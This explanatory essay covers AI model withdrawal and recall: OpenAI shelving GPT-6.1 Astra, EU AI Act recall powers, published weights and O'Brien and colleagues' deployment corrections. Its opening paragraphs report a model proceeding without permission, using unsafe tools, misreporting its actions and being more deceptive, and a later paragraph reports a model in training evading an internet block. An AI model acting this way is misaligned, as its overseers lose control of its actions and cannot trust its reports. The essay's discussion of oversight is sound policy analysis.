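OpenAI avoided the need for a withdrawal in September 2026 by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It had meant the model to carry out long tasks with little supervision in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

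The model had improved in another respect, giving up less often on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more work, but it may also try to get around rules that block it.

With GPT-4o, OpenAI had let good results outweigh a warning about behaviour. This time it put the warning first, as it had promised in 2025, though the warning was also much clearer. No customer depended on the new model yet, so OpenAI lost some revenue and time but broke nobody's product. The press accounts include no failure rates, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far the model fell short or what result would have been good enough.

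A model withheld from the public can still do harm inside the company. On 20 September another OpenAI model, still in training, got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. The company then paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

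### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The United States used export controls against Fable 5 because it had no law written for recalling AI models. The European Union has such a law in Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict its sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The Commission can fine a company that refuses such a request.

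The Commission can first demand documents. It can also evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. It may then hold talks with the company and make any promises the company offers in them legally binding. The Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk to require safety measures on the basis of an evaluation. Systemic risk is roughly a risk from the most capable models that could significantly affect the whole EU market. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, a recall must be "necessary and appropriate", but the clause on recalls does not itself require a serious and substantiated concern.

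This procedure would give a company a much better chance to respond to the evidence than Anthropic had in June. It would also be slower, and in an emergency the Commission would probably have to skip the optional talks. An EU order should be easier to apply to only some of a model's users, because a company can estimate a user's country from their internet connection but not their nationality. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the Italian privacy regulator intervened, while people elsewhere continued to use it.

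The Commission does not appear to have used its recall power by early October 2026, two months after receiving it. This is little evidence of whether the power works. The most relevant precedent is still the American order, which *Fable's return and fallout* calls the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, the finished products and services that can endanger people. Their makers will have to manage risks, test for accuracy, provide for human oversight, and correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including safety components in water and power supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery and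 medical devices.

Until then, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a faulty general-purpose model, but the Act does not require a firm that builds the same model into a water system to test the combination. Other safety laws may apply to that firm. The gap matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous when it controls a valve, and the model's maker may not know that anyone has connected it to one.

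### What an order can do about published weights

If the Commission ordered a recall of a model with published weights, the developer could stop distributing it and websites could remove their copies, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. If 100,000 people had a copy and 99% of them deleted it, the remaining 1,000 copies would work as well as before, and anyone who had one could share it. The same would happen if somebody stole the weights of a hosted model, which is one reason O'Brien and colleagues limit their plan to models whose developers still control access.

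How much this matters depends on the type of danger. If the fault could cause an accident, most users will want the repair. A hospital that runs a published model on its own computers has good reason to install a corrected version if it hears about the fault. Developers could keep a register of organisations that want safety notices. If the danger is misuse, people who want to misuse the model are the least likely to give it up.

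O'Brien and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could also act, because most large AI services, including those based on published models, run in their data centres. A cloud company could check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, help investigators trace who ran a model, and shut down a dangerous service at a government's request. These measures would limit large-scale use but would not stop someone from running a small model at home.

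Published weights also complicate the withdrawal of hosted models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, among other models, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 belongs to a Chinese series with published weights, and no order to Anthropic could have affected it.

### Smaller corrections than a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023, when most public work on the most capable models concerned tests before release. They expected those tests to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. They proposed five kinds of "deployment correction":

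| Correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an abusive customer, or keep the model available only to an approved list |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers, or stop the model from setting its own tasks |
| Restrict uses | Ban the model from high-stakes work, or from browsing the web |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market, and if necessary delete it |

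A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the limit on requests to its model, and users then turn the model into autonomous agents, some of which steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for several months while it tracks down the culprits, exempting only safety-critical customers on an approved list, such as emergency services.

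The plan requires the developer to decide in advance what would trigger a correction, who may order it and what each important customer will use instead. Some corrections should be automatic because software can do damage quickly. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. In another invented case, the service shuts down for most customers when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. This rule would catch a model that produces nonsense, but it would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because many users liked the answers.

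Companies now use several of the measures on the list. Mythos 5 is limited to approved users, Fable 5 filters requests and falls back to an older model, and OpenAI has rolled back a faulty update within days. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and would notify the government of serious ones. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes the whole toolkit as one layer of a broader defence. The companies may not have been following the 2023 proposal, since many of these measures were already common in computer security.

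Other parts of O'Brien and colleagues' proposals remain undeveloped. They wanted the industry to agree on when a model should be withdrawn, because a cautious company that withdraws its model may lose customers to a less cautious one. They suggested that developers might share the losses through an insurance pool, as shipowners do. They also wanted contracts to require fallbacks in critical services. CISA gives power and water companies similar advice, but following it is voluntary.

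### Harm from withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to shutting a model down, which is that in some industries the sudden loss of service could itself kill people. This danger grows as more products depend on the model.

In a hypothetical example, hospitals use a hosted model to write 200,000 summaries of patients' notes a day. A new version leaves out a serious allergy in one summary per 100,000, or twice a day. If the developer shuts the model down, doctors have to read the full notes in a hurry and miss a serious allergy in one patient per 20,000, or ten times a day. Shutting down would therefore cause five times as many missed allergies as leaving the faulty version in use. But if the previous version left out an allergy only once in a million summaries, restoring it would cut the omissions to one every five days.

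If the fault were worse, the developer should shut the new version down even without an older version to return to. For example, leaving out an allergy in one summary per 1,000 would mean 200 errors a day. The developer can make that choice sensibly only if it knows roughly what its customers would do without the model, so it has good reason to ask them before anything goes wrong.

Returning to an older model may not work, because the developer may have retired it or it may have the same fault. It may also accept only shorter documents, so that a product designed for the new model's limits fails when it switches. A company that builds a safety-critical product on a hosted model should therefore test the product with the fallback model too, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

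A fallback can also take over too late to prevent the harm. O'Brien and colleagues think that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, it would be safer to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a fallback.
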